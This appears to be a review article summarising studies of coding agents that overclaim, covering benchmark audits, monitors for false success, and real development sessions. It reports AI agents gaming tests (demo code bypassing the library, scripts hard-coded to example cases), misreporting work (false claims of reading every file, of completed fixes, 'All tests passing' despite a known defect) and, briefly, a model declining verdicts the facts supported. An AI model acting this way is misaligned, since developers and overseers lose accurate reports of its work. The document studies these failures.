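| Claude Opus 4.7 | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

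Without access, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries. Their unit tests didn't cover the interactive behaviour that the browser tests check. Only one agent considered a full browser test, and it decided against one because "the unit tests cover the logic". Its library failed 33 of the 222 tests, which was still the best result in this condition.

With access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The exception was a GPT-5.5 run that never used the tests, finished in about nine minutes and scored 161.

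The researchers then examined four parts of each library: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. In seven of the 12 runs with access, the demo page did at least one of these jobs with its own code. Across those seven runs, the libraries contained 12 parts that the demos never used and lacked another eight. One GPT-5.5 run put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines and delivered no library, yet it scored 221.

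### Replacing library code with code that does nothing

To confirm that a part was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced its main method with one that does nothing and reran the relevant tests. This is mutation testing with a much larger fault than usual. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resize tests passed both before and after the change, because the demo had its own code for resizing columns. The same change to a Claude run made 12 of the 29 tests fail, because that demo relied on the library.

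The researchers disabled all 12 unused parts, and no test result changed. They also disabled three parts that the demos used, and between 7 and 15 tests failed each time. Developers can do the same check with little effort. If disabling the code that an agent says it delivered makes no test fail, the passing tests are not evidence about that code.

They are not evidence against it either, because in the runs that used the tests, the researchers scored each agent's own demo. The unused library code might have worked well in another developer's page or crashed at once.

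In its final message, one GPT-5.5 run listed "selection/sort/sizing services" among its additions. This was true, but the demo used none of those services, and a reader would probably have wrongly assumed that the 222 passing tests covered them. Another GPT-5.5 run clearly overclaimed when its final message said it had implemented the "Table component library", because that library had no code for managing selection, sorting or column widths.

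### Whether the agents cheated

Ma and colleagues maintain that the agents did not cheat and that the tests were not faulty. The second claim is true in one sense. The original React table passes all 222 tests, so they require nothing that a correct version would lack. In the terms of Staats and colleagues, the tests are a complete oracle but not a sound one. Because they check how the table behaves and not where the code for that behaviour is, they also pass a demo with no library, which the instructions ruled out.

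The study describes no agent that read the test code, altered the tests or hard-coded their results, and the demos do sort rows and resize columns. But whether an agent gamed the tests depends on its aim, which is hard to infer from its messages. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds like gaming, and it left three of the four parts out of its library. In another, a Claude agent wrote that it wanted to find "the minimum implementation needed", yet its demo used the library for all four parts.

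The paper isn't consistent on the question either. Its introduction states flatly that the agent is not cheating. Its discussion gives two readings of why agents put the tested behaviour in the demo. One is "an integrity failure, gaming a proxy it knows to be a proxy", and the discussion cites the agents' messages as some support for it. The other is incompetence, meaning that the agents didn't recognize that a demo should use the library it demonstrates.

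Another possible explanation is that writing code directly in the demo is often the quickest way to make the next test pass, and no later test gives the agent a reason to move that code into the library. The records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also wasn't designed to test whether training rewards make such shortcuts more likely.

### What one task and 18 runs can establish

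The seven runs show that a nearly perfect score can come with a library that is partly unused or missing. Ma and colleagues leave open how often this happens on other tasks or with other agents, which these runs can't establish.

The evidence that access to the tests caused the problem is weaker than the table suggests. None of the six agents without access supplied a demo that the tests could run on, so the researchers wrote the demo pages and connected them to the libraries. The audit could therefore find missing parts in those runs, but hardly any unused ones. One of the six libraries had no code for moving between cells with the arrow keys, yet the audit recorded no problem with its keyboard navigation. Even so, the agents without access delivered code for nearly all the parts, while three of the runs with access left out eight parts in total.

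With the warning, Claude passed every test in all three runs and its demos used the library throughout, the best results in the study. Without the warning, two of Claude's three runs had unused or missing parts. GPT-5.5 had unused or missing parts in all five runs in which it used the tests, with or without the warning. The warning may have helped Claude, but three runs per condition are very few, and the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways.

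There is still a case for giving agents access to tests. Claude worked for 17 to 27 minutes without them and for 65 to 221 minutes with them, running the suite 35 to 114 times. Four of its six runs with access produced a table that passed every test and a library that the demo used. However, those four contained no unit tests and no packaging file for publishing the library, whereas all three Claude runs without access included both.

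### Two examples and six hidden cases

The browser tests covered nearly everything the table had to do. A check can also be too small, as in the benchmark that *AgentSWE* introduces (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026). In its 25 tasks, a coding agent builds or improves another agent, such as one that translates scientific papers.

For 20 of the tasks, the coding agent receives a written description of the requirements and two example cases. It can submit its work, see how well it did on the examples and try again. The researchers then freeze the work and run it on six hidden cases, which also test requirements that the description states but the examples leave out. In the translation task, one example is a four-page document, including one scanned page, to translate into Chinese. One hidden case is a two-column paper to translate into Japanese, in which a paragraph continues onto the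 next page. A language model grades each result from 0 to 100.

In ten of the tasks, the agent starts with an empty folder. The 50 runs on these tasks averaged 11.2 on the hidden cases, and 20 scored zero. The 11 runs that finished with at least 90 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, no better than the rest.

In one of the 11, Qwen3.6, a small open model, tried to build an agent that analyses databases. It wrote a 2,073-line script that looked for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for them. The script averaged 96 on the examples and crashed on all six hidden cases. The feedback on the model's last submission had already pointed out signs of this hard-coding.

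The gap comes only partly from fitting the examples, because the hidden cases also cover more of the requirement. The comparison is fairer in the five tasks where the agent improves an existing agent, because the example and hidden cases come from the same pool. In those tasks, the coding agents raised the score by an average of 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 points on the hidden cases. Some of that difference is due to chance, because the researchers kept whichever version scored best on a small set of examples, and a lucky version will usually do worse on new cases. But they also found code fitted to the examples in 14 of the 25 runs.

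Reading the code would not have revealed much about which agents would fail the hidden cases. A language model reviewed and scored the source code from all 50 runs that started with an empty folder, without running any of it. Excluding Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures, the code that scored zero on the hidden cases got an average review score of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the rest. When the researchers ran the finished agents on the hidden cases, 157 of the 270 recorded attempts failed outright, mostly because of errors or timeouts. Developers who rely on reading diffs could miss these failures, although a careful human reviewer might have done better than the model.

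The examples themselves were useful. In a separate trial on two tasks, providing two examples instead of none raised the average score from 0 to 34 on one task and from 4 to 34 on the other. Two more examples brought no further gain. The researchers also told the coding agent to write more cases of its own and run the whole program on them. The average rose from 39 to 49 on one task and from 30 to 31 on the other, but both increases were within the normal variation between runs.

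Scores can vary widely between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on three attempts at the same task under the same conditions. Most of the main results rest on a single attempt, so the ranking of the models is not credible, but the gap between examples and hidden cases recurs often enough to be credible.

### Nine reports that the records contradict

Wang, Qian and colleagues also compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. They covered 61 reports, from tasks that start with an empty folder and tasks that improve an existing agent.

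| | Reports | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

Six of the nine came from tasks that start with an empty folder. In four of those, the agent wrote that its code worked or that it had checked it, but it had never run the final version or the part in question. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its final program produced the required output for both examples, but the file it delivered differs from every version it had run. Its last edit may have been harmless.

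The other two contradict results the agents had already received. Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, the grader had given both examples 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations. More detailed comparisons of reports with execution records can show how agents come to misread such evidence.

In the tasks that involved improving an existing agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test items had scored zero in every round, but its own records contained scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four items on which the delivered version had become worse.

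Under the researchers' lenient rule, a report counted against the agent only if it contradicted the agent's own records. Failing the hidden cases was not enough, which explains why only nine reports were counted in a benchmark where so little worked. Many of the other 31 claims of completion were presumably accurate accounts of tests on two examples, about programs that failed on most other inputs. Those reports may be the greater problem for a user who reads "complete", because checking them against the log would reveal nothing wrong.

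Some of the agents that the coding agents built also misreported their work. In 13 of the 33 runs that added features to an existing product and delivered something, the finished agent claimed results that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One documentation-writing agent left four of its five required types of output empty on every hidden case and still reported the job complete.

### Most of the tests and few of the assignments

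Newer models do much better on individual tests but still rarely finish a large assignment. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) presents 101 software assignments, each from a different real project. The agent works in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who each know part of what the software should do. It starts with a short handover text and has to question the colleagues, resolve conflicting information, write the code and report what it has finished. Hidden tests then check the result.

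The two best of 11 models passed about 63% of the tests that fail before the requested change and should pass after it, but they completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed eight and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven.

The gap between these two figures is large partly because an agent has to pass all of these tests to complete an assignment. If an assignment had six such tests and an agent had an independent 63% chance of passing each one, it would pass all six only about 6% of the time. When Xuan gave two models, including GPT-6 Astra, the full requirements at the start, their pass rate on these tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but the share of assignments they completed didn't change. On the same assumptions, that share should have risen to about 24%. Almost every assignment therefore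 seems to contain something that these agents get wrong even when they have been told what to do.

Agents also reported which requirements they had completed, and 31% of those requirements failed their hidden tests. This is the closest result in these experiments to a rate of wrong "done" claims. But it isn't a rate of overclaims, because some of those agents may have had passing checks of their own, and some of the hidden tests may be too strict.

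*Take It From Here* (2026) separates the kinds of check more clearly. Its agents take over a project from a long history of earlier requests and have to make a further change. In one condition they received a correct statement of what the project should do afterwards, and the average results were:

| Check | Passed |
|---|---|
| The project builds | 96.4% |
| Existing features still work | 91.0% |
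| The requested change works | 9.0% |
| All of the above | 8.1% |

An agent that ran only the build and the old tests would have seen almost every check pass. It would probably have seen the same if it had changed nothing, since the project presumably built and worked beforehand. Pigott (2026) guards against this in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* by confirming that each task's grader gives zero both to the untouched project and to a change that has no effect. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on that benchmark, which awards partial credit. But on 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts. Pigott chose the tasks because current models find them hard, so these figures don't describe ordinary work.

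### Whether agents run their own programs

An agent without a supplied check can still run the program and observe the result. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models each build a small task-management service 15 times, each time from a specification in one of five formats. Canedo logged whether the agent ran its demo script, which exercises the service from end to end, at least once.

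| Model | Runs in which the agent ran the demo | Average quality score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 6.55 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 6.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 6.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.35 |

Canedo concludes that stronger models test their work more often and proposes the rate as a measure of capability. The table supports this only loosely. Haiku ran its demo more often than GPT-5 but had a lower quality score, and Gemini Flash never ran its demo but scored slightly above Gemini Pro. Knowing which company made a model helps predict the rate at least as well as knowing its quality score. All six models are well behind current ones, so the percentages are probably out of date.

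Running a demo also reveals little if the program hides its own errors. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found many such programs when it built more than 15 applications with five tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit. It sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns and published the findings in January 2026, based on tests done by November 2025. The study identifies kinds of fault to look for, but it reports no failure rates, so it doesn't show how common they are.

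In one example, a journal application had a button to summarize the day's entry. The agent had used a placeholder key for the AI service instead of asking for the real one, so every request failed and the application displayed a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day". A test that clicked the button and checked only that some text appeared would have passed. To catch the fault, a tester would have to write about a bad day, or try two different entries and notice that the summaries were the same.

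In another example, a shop should take 10% off any order over $40, but the agent took 10% off each item over $40. A single $50 item costs $45 under both rules, so the most obvious test passes. A customer who buys two $30 items should pay $54 but pays $60.

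## Experiments comparing agents' reports with execution records

Execution records list the files an agent opened and the commands it ran, so reports of those actions can be checked even when people could disagree about whether a patch is correct. One experiment compares reports with these records for reviews, in which an agent reads files and writes up what it finds. It measures claims about how much the agent read, so its rates don't show how often an agent's claim that something is fixed is false.

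### Claims to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks with planted defects.

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Write a brief on a billing service's security | 100 | 4 |
| Write a brief on the security of a cloud configuration | 100 | 1 |
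| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next round of work from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and each of their context windows could hold all the files for any task. The prompts did not pressure the agents to lie, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

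In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, in 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, which together make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. All of Opus 5's misleading reports contained an explicit false claim, while most of Grok-4.6's left the gap out.

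Some of the false claims were large. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proof files in full, but it had opened only one. An Opus 5 run reported reading all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had not opened 46 of them, including the one with the defect it missed. A GPT-5.6-terra run made the narrower claim that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent, and the agent had opened only 136.

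Agents can also report a gap clearly. Another Opus 5 run listed how many proofs it had read in each folder and told the user that the 113 unread ones in one folder were "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

### What counts as reading a file

OverclaimBench counts a file as "touched" if a tool's output showed the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. A single search result is enough, and the benchmark doesn't count an agent as overclaiming for skipping the rest of a touched file. GPT-5.6-sol, for example, wrote that it had read all 240 proofs. It had seen part of every file but only 57% of the lines, and the benchmark counts this as a complete review. Among all the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, so more runs would have counted as overclaims under a stricter rule.

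However, a good reviewer doesn't always need to read every file, which is a fair objection to treating 67.9% as a failure rate. An experienced engineer writing one page on a billing service's security might search for the code that handles passwords and card numbers and skip the rest. The objection also applies to some of the omissions. One GPT-5.6-terra run skipped 25 of the billing service's files but read all four that contained planted defects, and its report listed the areas it had covered without claiming to have read everything. Whether the report was misleading depends on what its reader assumed.

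The objection doesn't apply to the explicit claims, because an agent that reads selectively can say so. The safest figure is therefore the 409 of 1,140 runs (36%) that ended with a false claim to have read everything.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each incomplete review claimed full coverage, did not mention the gap or admitted it. When Smyth and colleagues repeated this step eight times, the judge gave the same answer every time for 91% of the reviews. This shows that the judge was consistent, but its answers could still be wrong.

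The rates also depend on the tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large tasks and spread the evidence over many files, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) used small repositories and one-line instructions, and offered agents a shortcut that only made the job look finished. Most of the 14 combinations of model and tool never took the shortcut and then reported the job done in 12 runs. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

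The same study compared final messages with command logs. It looked for agents that claimed passing tests without running any, left out a destructive command, or edited files and barely mentioned it. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the others never did. Much of the difference between the two studies is probably due to the amount of work involved. A small repository takes little effort to read, but 519 documents take a lot, and an agent can avoid that effort by falsely claiming to have read them.

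### Missed defects and subagents

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Unread files explain this difference better than the false claims do, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others. Agents that warned users of gaps in their review missed the most, at 76.8%.

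Smyth and colleagues tested splitting the reading among subagents as a remedy. In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, they required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the rest.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with an unread file, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
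| Share of those runs that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues emphasize that reviews that were still incomplete were no more likely to come with an honest report. But users would have seen fewer misleading reports overall, because many more reviews were complete.

The gaps also became smaller and probably harder to notice. The averages imply that an incomplete review left about 23% of the files unread without subagents and about 8% with them. The benchmark counts reading by both the main agent and its subagents, but the main agent usually sees only the subagents' summaries. If a subagent wrongly reported that it had finished, the main agent may have had no sign that a file was unread. Some of these overclaims may therefore be a subagent's mistake that the main agent repeated without checking.

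### Success reports and the final state

An agent can read every file and still fail at the task. Advani's study of false success instead compares what agents claimed with the state in which they left the simulated environment. It uses two benchmarks, tau2-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and AppWorld, in which they operate simulated apps for purposes such as payments, shopping and music. Neither benchmark involves repairing software, though agents in AppWorld write code to operate the apps.

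The tau2-bench data cover 9,876 runs by models from eight families, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by phrases in the agent's last message, such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. False successes made up 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. Their share of each model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

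Human labels for 200 of these runs agreed with the phrase rules 91.5% of the time. However, the rules check only for confident wording in a failed run, not whether the wording concerns the part that failed. For example, if an agent cancels the right flight but refunds the wrong amount, the run can count as a false success because the agent's last message truthfully says that the flight has been cancelled.

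False success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may be less likely to claim success when the customer can see that the task failed. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, and the telecom tasks also differ in other ways.

AppWorld needs no phrase rules, because the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes, and tests then inspect the state of the apps. Advani reports 1,425 false successes and 454 honest failures, so 75.8% of these failed runs claimed success. That share depends heavily on which runs the study kept:

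- Two of the four agent designs never recorded "fail", whatever happened. Advani dropped them because their status carried no information. Every failed run that they marked as finished would have been a false success, so keeping them would have raised the share.
- In the other two designs, 1,042 runs stopped without recording a status. Counting these as failures that made no false claim would have lowered the share to about 49%.

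A user would probably rather know how often a recorded "success" was false. In the two remaining designs, 1,425 of the 2,014 recorded successes (71%) were false, partly because the models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, were poor at the tasks. Current models presumably fail less often, so they would record fewer false successes even if they reported their failures no more honestly.

The logs show that agents that falsely reported success tended to read data repeatedly, for example by listing payments, and then finish without changing anything. If the task was to send a payment and the log contains no request to send one, the log alone is enough to reject the agent's claim of success.

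### Whether a monitor can spot false success

Advani also compared two kinds of monitor: a language model that read the run and judged whether the agent had completed the task, and a simple classifier trained on word frequencies. Each monitor's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen comparison run, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

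On tau2-bench, where the comparison runs were real successes, the best judge scored 0.64, and the classifiers scored about 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they hadn't seen in training. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as true. In some trials they also received the full task specification, but this didn't help.

The AppWorld scores of 0.95 for the classifier and 0.54 for the best judge establish much less, though they look more impressive. In the comparison runs, the agent failed and reported that it had failed. The classifier was predicting whether a failed agent had recorded "success" or "fail", which anyone can look up in the status field. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. No agent had, so a judge that was right every time would have given every run the same answer and scored 0.5.

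Advani also reports that the tau2-bench classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. If people check the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the judge finds 13%. But false successes made up half of the runs the classifier flagged and 58% of those the judge flagged. These figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with 45% of the judge's. At a rate of 45%, even a perfect judge could find at most 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of runs, far below the classifier's 72%.

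The 0.83 and 0.64 scores don't depend on how common false success is, so the classifier is probably the better monitor, though not by a factor of four to eight. It also needs retraining for each kind of task, because a classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored no more than about 0.7.

### A flush from the wrong place

If an agent claims it issued a refund and the refund is missing, the claim is false, but a passing test can be harder to interpret because the pass may be real without being evidence for the agent's claim. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces several such cases step by step. The clearest comes from Django, a framework for building websites.

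Programs often hold their output in memory before sending it on, and a "flush" sends it immediately. Django wraps the output stream of its commands in an object. When a command called flush on this wrapper, the underlying stream wasn't flushed. The task was to make the call flush that stream.

The official test has four steps:

1. Write "Working..." through the wrapper.
2. Call flush on the wrapper.
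3. Write "OK" through the wrapper.
4. Check that the underlying stream, here a mock, has received a flush call.

Gao gave the task to agents running on two small open models. Devstral's patch gave the wrapper a flush method that passes the request on to the stream. Qwen's patch made every write flush the stream but didn't fix the wrapper's own flush. Qwen's patch passes the official test because steps 1 and 3 each cause a flush, and step 4 doesn't check where the flush came from. The Qwen agent reported the issue as fixed.

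Gao traced the calls to find out which step had caused each flush. A further test cleared the record of flushes after a write, called flush on the wrapper and checked whether a new flush was recorded. Another used an output object that accepts writes but has no flush method, since the original code allowed such objects.

| Version | Official test | Flushes caused by step 2 | Wrapper's flush works by itself | Accepts output with no flush |
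|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fails | 0 | No | Yes |
| Developers' fix | Passes | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Devstral's patch | Passes | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen's patch | Passes | 0 | No | No |

Qwen's patch therefore left the requested operation broken and added a crash. Someone running an ordinary Django command might not notice, because each message now appears as soon as the program writes it. These faults would appear in less common code, such as a program that captures output in a custom object.

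Passing the official test also can't establish that calling flush works, even for a patch where it does. When Gao removed step 2, the developers' own fix still passed, probably because Python flushes the wrapper when discarding it at the end.

### A five-part record of the evidence

Gao describes each piece of evidence with five items, written (h, c, p, o, w).

| Item | Meaning | For Qwen's patch |
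|---|---|---|
| h | The exact version of the source code | Django with Qwen's patch |
| c | The check that ran | The official flush test |
| p | The phase in which the event happened | The body of the test |
| o | The operation that caused the event | The two writes |
| w | The witness, meaning the event that was observed | The stream received a flush call |

A test report usually gives the check and its result. Here the fault shows only in the fourth item, because the agent made a claim about the wrapper's flush but the evidence came from the writes.

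A report can also describe the wrong version of the code. In one of the AgentSWE runs described by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5's final report cited improvements made to a file in the fourth round of work. The benchmark had kept the third round's version because it scored higher, and in that version the agent's starting file was unchanged.

In another of Gao's Django cases, a Devstral agent edited a function that the test runner also uses during startup, and the edit used a name that the file never imported. Both requested test suites stopped before running any tests, so there was neither a pass nor a failure, but the agent reported a fix.

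Gao presents the record as a bookkeeping method, and the paper doesn't show that using it improves agents' work. In one comparison on four new tasks, models followed either an ordinary diagnostic procedure or one focused on operations, and with each they chose the right patch from a set of candidates in six of eight attempts. They also predicted every test result correctly in three of those attempts with the ordinary procedure, but in none with the other. In several of the paper's other repair cases, the project's existing tests already exposed the fault, so running more of them would have been enough to find it.

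### Right verdicts with wrong accounts

In a separate experiment, Gao had two models interpret the records of 16 checks. Some records were complete and others had parts missing, and the models saw the issue text half the time. In each output, the models had to give a verdict, report the facts accurately and claim no more than the record supported.

| Result | Outputs, of 128 |
|---|---|
| Verdict, facts and scope all correct | 95 |
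| Correct verdict, but wrong facts | 16 |
| Correct verdict and facts, but too broad a claim | 11 |
| No usable verdict | 6 |

All 122 verdicts the models delivered were correct, but 27 came with a false fact or an overstated claim. A benchmark that scored only verdicts would not have detected these problems.

Models can also be too cautious. In an earlier experiment, under one set of conditions, Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 outputs but gave the right verdict in only 32 of those. In the other eight, it declined to decide even though the facts it reported were enough for a verdict.

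These results are best read as demonstrations that such errors occur. The repair experiments used two models with 24 and 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, on 31 tasks chosen because they could show the mechanism. Gao is the paper's only author and discloses that OpenAI's Codex helped draft the text and prepare the code, tables and figures. The full experimental records are not yet public. Readers have to take less on trust with the flush case than with the counts, because the project, the test and the short patch are simple enough for another engineer to try.

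### Failing to notice or failing to tell

An agent that wrongly reports a fix may not have noticed that its test covers only part of what it claims to have fixed, or it may have noticed and left this out of the report. Better analysis of tests would help with the first problem, and more honest reporting would help with the second.

Failure to run tests is a less likely explanation for overclaims. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that agents ran tests in 99.7% of the requests it sampled. In 61.3%, the last run passed and the final message claimed success, although a second implementation of the counting rules gave 56.3%. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable logs. The study still confirmed 13 overclaims across all its agents. Yang and colleagues also found unsupported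 claims alongside genuine edits and passing checks in real sessions.

Some results suggest that models don't notice the gap. In the 11 outputs with correct facts and too broad a claim, the models had just stated the facts that should have limited the claim. Smyth and colleagues found another example when they gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In the runs where the model approved it, the model's report restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. The model also wrote that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one without any. It may have recognized a familiar argument and described that instead of checking the proof it was given.

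*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes experiments by Huang and colleagues in which the instruction "Be honest in your response" made agents disclose flaws more often in most of the eight scenarios. In those scenarios, the agents could apparently have disclosed more even without the instruction.

The instruction made no difference in one scenario. The log showed a narrow query with results and a broader one whose results never arrived, and the user asked a question that only the broader query could answer. None of 200 GPT-5.5 reports flagged the missing data, with or without the instruction. The model may not have detected that the data were missing, in which case a reminder to be honest would not have helped. It may also have detected the gap but treated the older results as good enough.

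In a *DecepEval* (2026) coding task designed to induce deception, by contrast, the agent clearly identified a defect but left the file unchanged. The visible tests passed anyway, and the agent reported "All tests passing" and declared the task complete.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) planted files with the same names as standard program modules, so that an agent running ordinary code could run a planted file by accident. Agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 74% of the trials in which the planted code ran, but most final reports didn't mention the issue. In one report, GLM-5.3 mentioned the planted file but claimed that it had never run, although the logs showed 19 executions. The agent may not have known that the file had run.

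Most of the OverclaimBench runs are harder to classify. The Sonnet 5 agent that opened one proof out of 240 had a complete list of its tool calls in context, and it didn't need any subtle reasoning about tests to see that the other 239 were missing. But it may not have consulted that list while writing its report. Advani noticed something similar in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often argued in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, which could discourage both checking and disclosure, but their experiment doesn't test this.

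## Reports by agents in real development sessions

Experimenters can check an agent's claims against a known answer, but they often choose tasks that bring out overclaims. Recorded sessions show what agents tell developers about work the developers wanted done. These sessions have no known answer, so researchers rely on the logs and on users' complaints.

### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

The largest such study is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Over a quarter of the sessions come from SWE-chat, and the rest are chat histories that developers exported with SpecStory and published on GitHub. The sessions include both command-line agents, such as Claude Code, and agents built into an editor, such as Cursor.

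Tang and colleagues looked for breakdowns that became visible when the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed 29,896 possible episodes, with quotations. In a second pass, it discarded almost half of them for lack of evidence. Many of the discarded episodes were claims that the agent had not done something, when it may have done it outside the chat log. Two people then checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of those 200 genuine.

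In 22.58% of the episodes (about 3,640), the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success or completion too early. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27%) were more common. An episode can have several labels, and over a quarter of the misreports also involved a broken instruction, such as when an agent said it had met a condition that it hadn't.

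In one session, a developer asked the agent to recheck task 211 item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation and code, run checks, and concluded that all 10 tasks were in place and the whole functional chain was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error because the database had no `extra_ips` column.

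The published case doesn't explain why the column was missing. The agent may not have written the code to create it, or it may have written correct code that never ran on the developer's existing database. In the second case, all ten items could have been present in the repository, and the agent's checks could have passed on a fresh database. But the developer had asked whether the feature worked, and adding one IP address showed that it didn't.

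Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message, so the growing share doesn't mean that agents misreported more often. The mix of tools also shifted toward command-line sessions, where misreporting accounted for 27% of episodes, compared with 20% in editors. Within each type of tool, the rise in share was not statistically significant.

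### 339 claims that agents took back

Yang and colleagues examined what agents get wrong when they misreport. They started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the session's records and could classify 339 of them.

| Category | Claims | Example |
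|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although two controls on the page still lacked the new dropdown |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "7 locations updated" with a tooltip, although one of the seven had only the supporting import |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | One audio component "doesn't carry audio data", although nothing had isolated it as the cause of the silence |
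| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories. The share for overstated success is probably higher here than among all misreports, because users notice it more easily. A user who tries a new feature soon finds out if it doesn't work, but has little reason to count tooltips or test the agent's theory about a bug.

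Yang and colleagues divide overstated success into three subtypes. The most common, with 110 claims, is overstated completeness, in which the agent says everything is finished but a required part is missing. In one session, the agent had to update an existing pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed the branch to the project's main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The tests didn't check where the code was pushed, so they couldn't have caught the mistake.

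In another 71 claims, agents said their code would work under a condition that it doesn't handle. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. But the default applied only to requests that didn't specify a limit, and the user interface always specified 100. In another session, an agent had to give database tables the same indexes whether they were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests comparing the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. However, its code stopped before adding any indexes if the table already had a key made up of several columns.

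In the remaining subtype, with 56 claims, the agent treats an intermediate result as proof that something works. One example is the OpenCode plugin that started with a mock client and then hung in the real program. The agent hedged by writing that the plugin "should" start normally, but it also assured the user that startup wouldn't hang. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the mock test passed and that startup in OpenCode still needs checking. The user would then know what to try next, and the report would take no longer to write.

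### A healthy server running old code

Evidence can also be genuine but come from a different version of the software. In one session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production, the live version customers use, was "deployed and healthy". A health check had shown a working service, but the result listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started.

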